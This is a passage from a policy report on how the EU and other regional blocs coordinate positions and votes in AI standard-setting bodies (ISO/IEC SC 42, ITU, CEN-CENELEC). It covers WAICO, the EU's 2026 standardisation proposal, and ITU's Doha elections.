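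WAICO may matter more as a voting group than as a publisher. Its 38 founders make up about a fifth of ITU's members and outnumber the EU's 27 states. Regional groups already agree on positions before ITU meetings, and WAICO's members could do the same in Shanghai, though no public report describes them doing so yet. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* argues that the organisation can shape how countries use AI without any formal authority. The Indian Express also expects it to have influence, but notes that China's earlier alternatives to Western-led institutions, such as the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, have had limited success.

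For the EU, joining WAICO would have political drawbacks. In October 2026 the news outlet Rapporteur reported that China had offered the Commission a seat, according to Philenews' *China to the EU*. Interfax's *European Commission Denies Receiving Chinese Invitation to Join World AI Organisation* reports that a Commission spokesman denied that any official invitation had arrived and said the EU already works on AI risks through the UN, the G7, the G20 and the OECD. The EU had also recently joined Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains. Reuters reported in August that Washington planned to warn Pax Silica's participants that they could not also belong to WAICO. Sytnik describes the warning as a draft and says the first test is likely to be Kazakhstan, which has signed up to both. If the United States enforces it, a country's choice of AI organisation could affect its place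 in the supply chain for chips.

### The joint route

ISO, IEC and ITU prefer to keep the work in the existing bodies. In December 2025 they issued the Seoul Statement at a summit that South Korea's standards agency hosted for more than 300 participants from 65 countries. According to ANSI's *International Standards Organizations Issue Seoul Statement on AI Standards* (2025), they committed to consider social as well as technical questions, better understand how standards affect human rights, bring a wider range of people into the work, and cooperate with companies on training and capacity building.

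None of these commitments assigns a topic to one of the three bodies or provides for a joint standard, so the statement does little to prevent forum shopping. But a bloc could still cite it in negotiations. For example, if a delegation objected that human rights did not belong in a technical document, European experts could reply that all three organisations had agreed to consider them.

ISO/IEC and ITU-T can also write a standard together. A joint team developed H.264, one of the most widely used formats for online video, and each body published it. A joint AI standard would have the support of ITU's member governments and of the companies that work through ISO/IEC. It would also have to satisfy both memberships, and IEC secretary-general Philippe Metzger told Stokel-Walker that it has become "much more difficult to reach consensus". For safety tests of frontier models, *The Role of AI Safety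 Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposes several parallel tracks, with government safety institutes keeping them consistent.

### What a wrong choice costs

A bloc that picks the wrong body may duplicate another body's standard. Suppose EU states spent three years on an ISO/IEC method for testing foundation models while other countries built their rules on ITU's F.748.44. Developers would have to run two sets of tests. The EU would also lose some protection in trade law, because a government that disliked the ISO/IEC method could base its regulation on the ITU one and argue that it too had followed an international standard.

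A bloc with few experts cannot work effectively in every standards body at once. A national body with four AI specialists cannot follow SC 42's five working groups, let alone ITU and IEEE. If it assigns them to too many groups, they will miss meetings, have little time to write comments, and take longer to build the attendance record that helps people win posts. A small member of a bloc probably gains more from following one working group closely than from nominal membership of five.

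The most wasteful mistake is to develop a standard that nobody adopts. In the late 1970s and 1980s, ISO and ITU's standards arm developed Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a family of protocols for connecting computers. European governments and the United States both told public buyers to prefer it. But universities and companies already had working networks that used TCP/IP, the protocols behind today's internet, and anyone could read the specifications for free. OSI products arrived late and were often expensive, and by the mid-1990s TCP/IP had become the dominant choice. OSI had the formal recognition and government support that a bloc might look for in a standards body, but the people who built networks had little reason to switch. Before choosing a body, a bloc should ask the developers, auditors and regulators who would have to use the body's standards whether they would accept them.

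## How the EU forms and promotes a common position

Once a bloc has chosen a standards body, its members have to agree on what to ask for there. In the EU, this involves experts from companies and the public sector, national committees, the European standards organisations and the Commission. None of them can order EU countries' national standards bodies to vote the same way in ISO or IEC, so a common position depends on persuasion.

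### From an expert's idea to a national vote

Suppose a researcher at a French university thinks SC 42's draft definition of an AI incident is too narrow. She cannot send a comment to SC 42 herself, so she joins the AI committee of AFNOR, the French standards body. National bodies run "mirror committees" like this one to follow a particular international or European committee and decide the country's position on its drafts. Companies, ministries, universities and associations send representatives, and some national bodies charge them to take part.

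If the French committee agrees with her, AFNOR submits the wider definition to SC 42 as a French comment and considers the response when it votes. AFNOR may also nominate her to the working group drafting the text. She would serve as an individual expert, so AFNOR could not dictate what she says.

France has only one vote in SC 42, the international AI committee, so when it makes a request, it needs other national committees, including the German, Italian and Dutch ones, to make the same request. JTC 21, the European AI committee, is a convenient place to ask them because its members come from the same national bodies. But JTC 21's task is to write European standards, and an agreement reached there does not bind anyone in SC 42.

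CEN and CENELEC have much firmer rules for their own standards. Once their members adopt a European standard, every national body must publish it, even if it voted against it. Rühlig (2023) told a commission that advises the US Congress, in *Transatlantic tech de-risking from China*, that any national standard contradicting it becomes invalid. European national bodies are therefore bound by the same standards at home, though they can still disagree about them in the international bodies in Geneva.

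### Who can instruct whom

| Who | What they can do | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| National governments | Choose the national standards body, send officials to its committees, pay for experts | Direct a private body's votes, unless national law or a contract allows it |
| National standards bodies | Decide their country's vote in CEN, CENELEC, ISO and IEC | Dictate what an expert says in an ISO/IEC working group |
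| CEN and CENELEC | Adopt standards that all their members must publish | Decide how their members vote in ISO or IEC |
| European Commission | Request a European standard, help pay for it, and refuse to recognise the result | Force CEN or CENELEC to accept the request, or instruct a national body |

In much of Europe the national standards body is private. According to Rühlig, the state's only part in developing standards is to choose which organisations do the work. In Germany, a contract with the government has required DIN to take account of the public interest since 1975, but it does not give the government the right to direct DIN's votes. Ireland's standards body is a state agency, so ministers there have more control.

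EU law can sometimes bind how member states vote in an international organisation, even one the EU has not joined. The EU's Court of Justice upheld this in 2014 for the International Organisation of Vine and Wine, because EU wine law incorporated that organisation's recommendations. The ruling could matter at ITU, where governments vote. It is hard to apply at ISO, where Germany's member is the national standards body DIN, so the German government would have no vote to cast even if the EU obliged it to support an AI standard.

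The Commission has more influence over European standards than over international ones. Article 10(1) of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), the main EU law on standardisation, allows the Commission to request a standard from CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, which may refuse. If they accept, the Commission can still decline to cite the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal. Without that citation, a company that follows the standard is not presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

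The American system is looser. ANSI represents the United States in ISO and IEC but has no authority over the country's other standards organisations, almost 300 of which are accredited. But the US government has far more technical staff of its own. Rühlig puts NIST's 2023 budget at $1.24 billion and notes that Europe has no equivalent of the agency, which does research and promotes American standards. The Commission can request a standard on testing AI models, for example, but it relies heavily on outside experts to write one.

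### The tools the EU has built since 2022

The Commission published a standardisation strategy on 2 February 2022. With it came a proposed change to the 2012 regulation, a report on how that regulation was working and a list of the year's priorities (EUbusiness, *EU standardisation strategy*, 2022). The European Commission (2023) summarised the strategy's aims as anticipating needs in strategic areas, improving the governance and integrity of the European system, strengthening European leadership in global standards, supporting innovation, and training the next generation of experts.

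Under the strategy, the Commission appointed a chief standardisation officer and set up a High-Level Forum, where member states, standards bodies, industry, civil society and academia advise on priorities. Forum members also make voluntary pledges. For example, CEN and CENELEC (2025) promised to improve education about standards because they regard ignorance of the system as one of the biggest barriers to participation. The forum lets national bodies compare their plans, but it cannot commit them to vote a particular way.

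Parliament and the member states then changed the 2012 regulation. They reached a provisional agreement in October 2022, and Parliament voted at its November session, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). Under the amendment, only national bodies from EU and EEA countries can decide whether to accept a Commission request for a standard, start the projects needed to fulfil it, and adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standard. The Greek news site Newsbomb reported that the standards organisations had six months to change their internal rules.

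The change affected ETSI most, because its member companies had previously shared in these decisions. In CEN and CENELEC, it excluded the British, Swiss and Turkish bodies from the final decisions on requested standards. All of them can still help draft the standards. Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, argued that standards on subjects such as data protection in AI had to reflect Europe's democratic values.

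The amendment affects ISO and IEC only indirectly, since it gives the EU no new power in either. Many European standards begin as international ones, and the people who draft an ISO/IEC text know that only EU and EEA bodies will decide whether it can be used to meet a Commission request.

Funding for experts probably matters more to the work in SC 42. The EU gives grants to the European standards organisations and to groups that represent small firms, consumers, workers and environmental interests. The EU-funded project StandICT.eu has paid individual specialists to take part in international work on information technology standards. In BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), consumer groups asked for enough public funding to follow the work up to international level, and for the right to chair European technical committees. Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology industries,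 wants tax incentives for companies that take part and funding for small firms.

Short grants may not be enough for experts to win posts, since experience was the main predictor of appointment in Baron and Kanevskaia's study. A one-year travel grant helps an expert comment on one draft but, unless renewed, does little to make her a plausible convenor.

The EU also pays for observers abroad. CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, with support from the Commission and the European Free Trade Association, keep a seconded expert in China and another in India. The office in China, SESEC, wrote the report on the Chinese AI committee's December 2025 meeting. European delegations can use such reports to decide which drafts need early attention. The observers have no mandate to negotiate and can report only on meetings that their hosts let foreigners attend.

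### The Commission's proposal of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 one. The main reason was delay in setting standards. An evaluation in 2025 had criticised the slow pace, according to EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service. When the European Commission (2025) opened a consultation in September 2025, it had also promised that the revision would reinforce the EU's influence in international standardisation.

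According to the newspaper ABC Color, the regulation applies to standards that the Commission requests, about 3,650 of the 27,000 European standards in force. An unnamed EU official told the paper that China was investing heavily in a "global race" to set product standards. The Commission noted that the EU still lacks its own standards in key technologies, including AI.

The Commission's proposed revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012 would contribute to stronger EU coordination in international bodies while respecting WTO principles, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that the Commission also wants an Expert Centre on European Standardisation to provide "strategic steering" and coordinate across policy areas.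 *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists a chief standardisation officer alongside the centre. Since that post already exists, the proposal may mainly give it a firmer legal basis.

The Commission's announcement does not mention any power for the centre to instruct national bodies in ISO or IEC. The centre could still help by doing preparatory work that no single national body has a duty to do. Before an SC 42 meeting, for example, its staff could compare the comments that EU national bodies plan to submit, identify contradictions and suggest shared wording. National bodies would have to share their drafts early, and those with strong domestic industries might be reluctant.

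According to ABC Color, the new law would explicitly allow European standards to depart from international ones, though they would normally continue to follow them. The change may be smaller than it seems, since WTO rules already allow departures from international standards that would be ineffective or inappropriate. In BEUC's 2024 paper, consumer groups had already asked for similar flexibility, with Europe reviewing international standards and writing its own versions where necessary.

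An explicit power to depart from international standards could strengthen the EU's bargaining position in SC 42. Companies that sell worldwide dislike having to follow two standards, so other delegations might accept European wording to avoid a separate European standard. But European experts might also put less effort into an international text if they expected to replace it in Europe. Orgalim wants close alignment with international standards and a system for recording where harmonised standards originate and how well they match international ones. Such records would make it easier to measure Europe's influence.

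The Commission could decide case by case to restrict work on sensitive products to organisations from the EU or like-minded countries. ABC Color gives defence as an example of a sensitive sector, but it is unclear whether AI would count or who would decide which countries are like-minded. Banning American companies would affect an AI committee very differently from banning Chinese ones, because American companies develop most of the leading models.

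The Commission hopes to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. It would set clearer deadlines, let companies use interim documents to show compliance while experts finish the full standard, and make more use of specifications written elsewhere. If standards are missing, it could adopt its own technical requirements, called common specifications. Eunews reports that the Commission could also send requests to standards organisations other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI after consulting those three, and that it expects companies to save €300 million a year.

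Finishing sooner could also help European experts internationally, because they could offer their standard to ISO/IEC as a starting point. But four years is still very long for AI. If the Commission had requested a standard when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a four-year process would have delivered it in November 2026, several generations of models later. The average also covers every kind of product, so it is a poor guide to how long an AI standard would take. JTC 21's own standards for the AI Act are already late.

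After rulings by the Court of Justice, the Commission wants to put standards developed under EU law in free online repositories. This could strain relations with ISO and IEC, which sell their standards and hold copyright in many of the texts that European bodies adopt.

Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must both approve the proposal, and either may change it. The 2012 regulation applies in the meantime. The clearest sign of governments' views came before the proposal, in May 2026, when a group of member states asked the Commission to keep standardisation separate from a wider reform of product law, as EPRS reports. CEN and CENELEC's *European Product Act* also called for two legal acts, one of them a revised standardisation regulation. Political agreement on the 2022 amendment took eight months even though the change was narrow, so replacing the whole regulation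 will probably take longer.

### Objections to the proposal

CEN and CENELEC support faster work but think parts of the proposal would weaken the standardisation system it is meant to improve. Their main concern is fragmentation, according to Area C's *Europa, necessario sistema di normazione solido e non frammentato*. They want the EU to avoid parallel routes, build on existing structures, and keep the system independent and financially sustainable.

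The objection to parallel routes is partly valid for a bloc that wants international influence. If the Commission gave a request to a body that lacks CEN and CENELEC's agreements with ISO and IEC, the result might come sooner but have no direct route into SC 42. European experts would also have one more committee to attend. The Commission says it would use other organisations only for urgent or highly specialised needs. CEN and CENELEC also have an interest in the outcome, since their members would lose some control over the work and could lose income from selling standards.

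Small firms have a different complaint, which SMEunited, an association of small businesses, set out in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026). It argued that the proposal risks reducing small firms' role in standardisation to supporting EU legislation, when many of them use standards for commercial reasons, such as making parts that fit a customer's machine. On 3 December, in Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), SMEunited and two other groups welcomed the proposal's objectives but called for stronger representation. The proposal does contain new duties to include small firms, and it requires national bodies to reduce these firms' costs of taking part. Lower fees would help, but a skilled employee's time usually costs a small company more than the fees do.

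ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, wanted targeted amendments rather than an overhaul, according to CEN and CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*. It warned that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency, and asked that the Commission keep final responsibility for checking that harmonised standards comply with EU law and fundamental rights. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises EU institutions on behalf of employers, unions and other groups, shares the concern about inclusiveness but also calls for stronger EU coordination in international standard-setting in *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*.

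Adach, writing for OpenForum Europe, is more enthusiastic about the proposal and expects open-source organisations to benefit significantly. Much of their work happens outside CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, so they gain if the EU makes more use of outside specifications. Internet engineers have a similar stake, and the Internet Architecture Board (2025), which oversees the IETF's technical direction, commented on the revision in December 2025, ten months before the proposal appeared.

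The plan to exclude some foreign participants may be the most contentious part. In April 2026, ETSI objected to a similar idea in Article 100(4)(a) of the proposed Cybersecurity Act 2. That provision would exclude suppliers that the Commission designates as "high-risk" from work on the cybersecurity standards it requests, according to Help Net Security's *EU cybersecurity standards are at risk if supplier ban passes* (2026). ETSI, which has more than 900 member organisations in 64 countries, argued that a company shut out of European work could remain active in ITU, ISO and IEC and shape the international versions of the same standards, which would reduce Europe's influence.

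ETSI cited a precedent from 2019, when the US Commerce Department added Huawei to its Entity List, which restricts technology exports to the companies on it. Some American companies then avoided technical discussions in standards meetings that Huawei attended, for fear of breaking the law. The restrictions hurt American companies but did not remove Huawei from the meetings, and the department later softened them.

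Supporters of the 2022 amendment argued that it would not create trade barriers. Eurosmart's *Feedback on the revision* (2022), from a digital security industry association, pointed out that non-European organisations could still contribute to the content of standards. This was reasonable at the time, because the amendment restricted only who takes the final decisions. The argument does not apply to a rule that also keeps companies out of the drafting.

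Critics may also fear retaliation. China could exclude European companies from its national committees, where many take part to sell in the Chinese market. If EU bodies regularly voted together in SC 42, China or the United States would also have more reason to organise voting groups of their own, and WAICO's 38 founders would be an obvious starting point for China. European experts who arrived with a fixed position would have less room to bargain over wording in working groups that decide by consensus. These predictions are plausible, but the American case is weak evidence of retaliation because it shows a country damaging its own position rather than a rival retaliating.

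### Who speaks for Europe

A common European position may still reflect the interests of companies based elsewhere. The doctoral thesis *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, Institut Polytechnique de Paris, 2025) concludes that large multinationals are over-represented and have significant influence in the European standards organisations. Gornet interviewed experts from JTC 21 about how they draft and negotiate standards. Those from large companies tended to work in teams, while academics and civil society experts struggled to find the time and money to take part and were often frustrated.

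Interviews are good evidence of how participants experience the work, but a count is needed to show how many seats companies hold. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying and so is not a neutral source, reported that 55% of JTC 21's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. That figure combines European and foreign companies, and it counts a silent member the same as someone who writes half a draft. If Gornet is right about teams, a simple count probably understates the influence of large companies.

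Companies are even more dominant in global industry consortia for information technology standards, where vendors and other commercial organisations make up 93.6% of participants, according to figures that Rühlig cites. Consumer groups account for 3.8%, universities and research institutes for 2.5%, and government agencies for 0.2%. These consortia are associations of companies, so the figures should not be used to estimate participation in JTC 21. But they suggest that the Commission may get faster results from a narrower group of people if it sends more requests to outside organisations.

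The 2022 amendment does little to limit foreign companies' influence. It reserves final decisions on requested standards for EU and EEA national bodies, but those bodies get their positions from mirror committees, which a foreign company with a local subsidiary can usually join. An American AI developer with staff in Paris, Berlin and Dublin could argue for the same change in three national committees. If the French, German and Irish bodies then supported the change in JTC 21, it would look like agreement between three countries.

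The change would not necessarily be bad for Europe. Few European companies develop frontier models, so a committee without American developers would know much less about how they train and test their systems. The American developers' employees may also be Europeans who disagree with their head office. The harder problem is that nobody else on the committee may be able to check a developer's claim that a proposed test is impractical. Public funding for independent experts would help more with that than a rule about nationality.

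Gornet also found that standards organisations avoid hard choices about values by keeping their standards general, and that JTC 21's main standard, the AI trustworthiness framework, risks largely repeating existing legal and ethical requirements. A vague European text is difficult to promote abroad. If JTC 21 cannot agree on how to measure fairness, for instance, EU delegations have no specific method to propose in SC 42, and another country's method may become the starting point.

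Outsiders have trouble judging this work because so little of it is public. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her office cannot force the Commission to comply. A public register of each expert's employer and source of funding would be a good start if it also covered the national mirror committees, where countries decide how to vote.

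## How other regions pool votes and expertise

In ISO and IEC, EU governments have to persuade national standards bodies, many of them private, before their countries can vote together. At ITU, governments cast the votes themselves, so a regional position is easier to organise. Most of them prepare for conferences in one of six regional groups, which RCC's *Third Informal Interregional Preparatory Meeting for the 2026 ITU Plenipotentiary Conference* (2026) lists:

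- Europe: the European Conference of Postal and Telecommunications Administrations (CEPT)
- Africa: the African Telecommunications Union (ATU)
- Arab states: the League of Arab States
- Asia and the Pacific: the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity (APT)
- the Americas, including the United States: the Inter-American Telecommunication Commission (CITEL)
- mostly post-Soviet states: the Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC)

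Some countries belong to two groups. Egypt, for example, prepares with both the African and the Arab states. Cuba belongs to none, though it joined an RCC meeting in July 2026. All 27 EU states are in CEPT, which has 19 other members, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine.

### From a national idea to a common proposal

ITU's highest body, the Plenipotentiary Conference, meets every four years to elect ITU's leaders and set its policy. It last met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. According to ITU's *Documents*, only governments can submit proposals to the conference, so a regional group's common proposal is formally a joint text from the states that sign it. The group drafts the text and collects the signatures.

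CEPT's guideline is that a text should go forward as a European common proposal only if at least ten members intend to sign it and no more than six oppose it (Bird, 2026, *European Preparations for PP-26*). The EU states can easily find ten signatures among themselves, but any seven of CEPT's 46 members can block a text by opposing it. A member that disagrees with an approved text may submit its own alternative, but it should tell the group first and still work with the others towards a consensus during the conference.

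The African group began preparing for the Doha conference at a meeting in Namibia in July 2024, more than two years ahead. It set up three working groups that matched the conference's committees, with chairs from Zimbabwe, Egypt and Tanzania. By 30 April 2026 these groups had about 65 draft proposals to consider, according to ATU (2026). ATU had already met the March deadline for proposals on changes to ITU's founding treaties, submitting a common proposal to leave them unchanged. Other proposals were due in July, with a final cut-off on 19 October.

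The groups also negotiate with each other before the conference. Representatives of all six met in Geneva in January and April 2026 and in Nassau in September, and planned another meeting in Riyadh in October. CEPT and ATU invited outsiders to share their priorities. If two groups find in April that they want nearly the same thing, they can merge their texts before their members publicly commit to different versions.

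At the conference, a coordinator usually presents the group's text on each topic and defends it in the smaller meetings where delegates combine rival drafts. ITU conferences rarely vote on such texts, so 40 signatures do not guarantee adoption, but they make the proposal hard for other delegates to ignore. The system also saves labour, since a ministry with two telecoms specialists can follow two topics itself and rely on its neighbours for the rest.

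### How AI fared in Doha

ITU's members had agreed on a resolution about AI at their previous conference, in Bucharest in 2022. In 2024, the assembly that sets the programme of ITU-T, the standardisation sector, adopted its own AI resolution, Resolution 101, in New Delhi. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) sorts its AI activities into three areas: solutions and knowledge, skills and capacity, and standards and policy. The regional groups disagreed about how much further ITU should go.

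The African group wanted to discuss ITU's role in AI governance, which ATU listed as a key issue in January 2026. ITU's *WTDC 25 Provisional Final Report* (2025) also describes African proposals, from an April 2025 meeting in Nairobi, to include AI in the questions that ITU's development sector studies. According to RCC (2026), the post-Soviet group's drafts covered AI's opportunities and risks, as well as the "standardization gap", ITU's term for the unequal ability of rich and poor countries to take part in standards work.

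CEPT moved more slowly. By 30 April it had agreed on only three common proposals, all to leave existing resolutions unchanged, and *European Preparations for PP-26* (Mattsson and von der Emden, 2026) listed AI among the topics still under discussion. On 8 June, EU ministers approved their own negotiating lines, in which they supported ITU's AI work "within its mandate" and alongside other UN agencies, and warned against duplicating other organisations' work. *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (Council of the EU, 2026) also calls CEPT the EU's primary framework for regional coordination, so the EU did not plan to negotiate as a separate group.

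In Doha, 179 states agreed by consensus to promote the secure and interoperable use of AI, support international AI standards, and help developing countries build the skills to benefit from the technology, according to IT-Online (2026). The African group got a commitment on skills. The EU seems to have kept ITU's role limited, since the published summary includes no new power to regulate AI.

Neither result is strong evidence of influence. Wealthy countries had little reason to oppose training, and the United States dislikes intergovernmental AI rules at least as much as the EU dislikes duplication.

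### The election for Deputy Secretary-General

Regional groups also try to win posts. ITU's member states elect five officials by secret ballot, and each state has one vote. A candidate needs more than half of the valid votes. If nobody has a majority after three rounds, the top two candidates go to a fourth. According to ITU, states behind on their contributions cannot vote. ITU's *Elections* indicates that a state can transfer its voting authority to another. ISO and IEC forbid such transfers.

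Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the United States ran unopposed for Secretary-General and won 164 of 173 votes, according to ITU's announcement, republished in Business News This Week as *ITU Member States re-elect Doreen Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General* (2026). The contest for her deputy was much closer. Two of the three candidates, Carlos Baigorri of Brazil and Stephen Bereaux of the Bahamas, came from the Americas. The third was Adel Darwish of Bahrain. Infobae's *La estadounidense Bogdan-Martin, reelegida al frente de la UIT* (2026) reports that none of them won a majority in either of the first day's two rounds.

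By the reported count, the two candidates from the Americas won 65 and 56 of the 175 votes in the second round, and Darwish came last with 54. His rivals had 121 votes between them, and 88 were needed to win. If the weaker rival had withdrawn, the other would have needed only 23 of those 56 votes, or about two in five. Instead, Darwish won the third round with 90 of 177 votes. ITU's announcement of the final results names him but gives no count. The Arab League confirmed the 90 votes, according to Sada El-Balad's *9 دول عربية تفوز بعضوية مجلس الاتحاد الدولي للاتصالات* (2026).

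The Americas may therefore have lost the post because the region was split. But Darwish gained 36 votes in a single round, and because the ballot was secret, nobody outside the delegations knows which countries switched to him. If the same countries voted in both rounds, at least 34 of those votes came from countries that had backed a rival. Some may have supported a neighbour in the early rounds out of courtesy and then switched to the candidate they preferred. Others may have traded their vote for support in another election. It is also unclear whether Brazil's supporters would have accepted the Bahamian candidate, or the reverse. The Caribbean states have their own telecommunications union, which had backed Bereaux for a different ITU post in 2022, according to Bahamas Press' *Bereaux gets PM Davis' endorsement as next ITU BDT Director* (2022).

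The 2022 election for head of the Development Bureau, which helps poorer countries expand their networks, shows that a divided region can still win. Four Africans sought the post. Cosmas Zavazava of Zimbabwe received 59 votes in the first round, when a rival from Cameroon took 11, and then 81 and 101 in the next two, according to ITU. Bereaux received 47, 59 and 63. Repeated rounds gave Zavazava's supporters time to unite behind him, whereas the Americas still had no single candidate after two rounds in Doha. In the 2022 election for deputy, a split in the Asia-Pacific region made no difference. The candidates from South Korea and Samoa won 59 and 12 votes, together well below the 105 for Lithuania's candidate, according to ITU's results.

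Europe won two of the three posts that run ITU's sectors. Eric Fournier of France will head the Radiocommunication Bureau and Nele Leosk of Estonia the Development Bureau, according to Business News This Week (2026). Africa lost the Development Bureau post to Leosk. Zavazava had won it four years earlier, and ATU had nominated him to keep it. Seizo Onoe of Japan won a second term in the third post, running the bureau that supports ITU-T's standards work. He first won it in 2022, against candidates from Tunisia and Germany.

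### Seats on the Council

The conference also elected 48 states to serve until 2030 on the Council, which supervises ITU. The Council manages working groups and prepares the budget, but it doesn't write standards. Each of five geographical regions has a fixed number of seats. The regions don't match the political blocs, so a bloc can win seats in more than one region. The table compares each bloc's share of ITU's 194 members with its share of the new Council. The rows overlap because some countries belong to more than one bloc.

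| Bloc | ITU members | Share of members | Council seats | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 28% | 13 | 27% |
| CEPT | 46 | 24% | 13 | 27% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 17% | 7 | 15% |
| EU | 27 | 14% | 9 | 19% |
| Arab League | 21 | 11% | 9 | 19% |
| ASEAN | 11 | 6% | 3 | 6% |

The Arab states did best for their size. They won four seats reserved for Africa and five reserved for Asia and Australasia, which they credited to two years of joint preparation. CEPT also won seats in two regions, taking all eight for Western Europe and all five for Eastern Europe and northern Asia, a region that includes Russia. When memberships overlap, two groups can claim the same success. ATU listed Sana Zairi of Morocco as an African candidate for the board that interprets ITU's radio rules, and the Arab League later celebrated her election as an Arab success.

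Regional backing does not always settle an appointment. States normally accept a regional group's agreed nominees for working-group posts without objection. But at ITU's development conference in November 2025, several states contested the appointment of Russian experts, according to RCC's *WTDC-25 Appoints Russian Experts to Key ITU-D Leadership Posts* (2025). The conference appointed three Russians anyway. RCC presents the dispute as a break with custom. European governments would describe it as a response to the war in Ukraine, since the EU's position for Doha commits its members to common principles on Russia and Belarus in international bodies.

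### Regional standards bodies and AI strategies

These groups have no role in ISO or IEC, where regional standards bodies are the nearest equivalent. The African Organisation for Standardisation (ARSO), founded in 1977 and based in Nairobi, harmonises standards to ease trade within Africa. The Gulf states have a joint standardisation organisation in Riyadh. An ASEAN committee encourages members to align their national standards with international ones. In the Americas, the Pan American Standards Commission includes ANSI, the US national body, so Latin American countries can hardly use it to organise against a position the United States supports.

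A regional standards body can help its members only if enough of them take part in the relevant committee. SC 42 has grown considerably since 2020, and about a third of its members are now from developing countries. Kenya, Uganda, Saudi Arabia and Singapore have all been P-members. This gives each region a few votes, but far fewer than the EU states have together. A region could also ask national bodies outside SC 42 to vote on the committee's enquiry and final drafts, but SC 42's members would have settled most of the content by then.

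It is hard to tell what these countries have proposed, because ISO does not publish which national body suggested a project. Their regional AI policies give some idea of what they might want. The African Union endorsed a continental AI strategy in July 2024, which calls for more investment in data, computing and skills, and for protection against harms such as bias. Latin American and Caribbean governments adopted the Santiago Declaration on AI ethics in October 2023. Both documents set out aims and principles, but a working group needs something more specific, such as a definition or a method of measurement. African or Latin American experts would have to turn these priorities into draft text before submitting them.

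ASEAN's position is a little stronger. Its *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, published in February 2024, is voluntary and written for companies. It describes how to assess an AI system's risk, decide how closely people should supervise it, and explain its use to customers. ASEAN added a guide to generative AI the following year. Much of the original guide resembles an earlier Singaporean framework, so a Singaporean expert in SC 42 could propose a procedure that the region's governments have accepted and some companies have tried.

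None of these regions has a law like the EU AI Act to support its standards work. If SC 42 rejects a Kenyan proposal, Kenya cannot credibly threaten that developers will face a separate African standard across a market of 54 countries. Its delegates have to rely on the quality of their proposal and on allies.

### What limits small delegations

Money is the most obvious limit. A national body has to pay dues to ISO and IEC, travel costs for several meetings a year, and the salaries of the people it sends. In poor countries, the same few specialists may also be drafting the national AI policy and advising the telecoms regulator. ITU's annual report on AI governance, citing researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, finds that many delegations from the Global South lack the money and time to take part. It also says that large technology companies gain disproportionate influence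 because their staff attend for up to 80 hours a week, presumably a total for a whole team.

Language barriers are less visible in the statistics. ITU publishes its main documents in English, French, Spanish, Chinese, Arabic and Russian, but not in Portuguese, Indonesian or Swahili. Working groups in ISO and IEC normally draft in English. A delegate who can follow an English presentation may still struggle to object to the word "shall" and suggest a better clause in the two minutes before the group moves on.

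Remote meetings are now routine and reduce travel costs. CEPT's preparatory meetings allowed online participation, as did APT's four-day session in Bangkok in spring 2026. But much of the bargaining happens informally during coffee breaks, and a meeting held during the working day in California takes place overnight in Jakarta. Remote access is therefore more useful for following a discussion than for building a coalition.

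Newcomers also need training in the procedures. Before Doha, ITU ran online sessions on how to draft a resolution and submit it through the conference's software (*Virtual training on preparation of proposals for PP-26*, 2026). ITU also pays for some delegates from low-income countries to attend its meetings. ISO encourages "twinning", in which national bodies from a developed and a developing country share work, for example by appointing a convenor and a co-convenor. This could give the less experienced body a post and a colleague to learn from, though a co-convenor who does none of the drafting would learn little. Twinning also gives the experienced partner a friendly delegation.

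A group of small countries could save more by sharing one mirror committee. Kenya, Uganda and Rwanda, for example, could pool their AI experts, each follow a different SC 42 working group, and agree on comments together. Each national body would still have to consult at home and cast its own vote. The East African Community already has joint committees that write common standards for its members, so the practical arrangements would not be new.

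Very little evidence shows which of these remedies works best. Programmes tend to count participants or courses. SC 42 has grown since 2020 alongside all of these remedies, but ChatGPT may have contributed as much to that growth as any training scheme. A better test would record whether the people who received help still attended three years later, how many comments they submitted, and whether the committee accepted any that other members had opposed.

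### Help with capacity, or recruitment of votes?

China runs one of the largest standards cooperation programmes with developing countries. According to Chinese government figures summarised by SESEC, it has signed 65 cooperation documents on standards with 48 countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, its overseas investment and infrastructure programme. Standards also feature in 42 of its 138 intergovernmental cooperation agreements with these countries, and in negotiations to upgrade its free-trade agreement with ASEAN.

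The examples come mostly from farming and construction. In Zambia, China supported a demonstration zone of almost 67,000 hectares, and the two countries developed more than 30 agricultural standards. Zambian farmers reportedly raised their marigold oil yield by 15%. Indonesia's high-speed railway between Jakarta and Bandung uses Chinese technical standards for its track, tunnels and signals, with local adjustments. China also arranged for 44 Belt and Road countries to recognise its standard for iron pipe fittings, which made its exports easier to sell.

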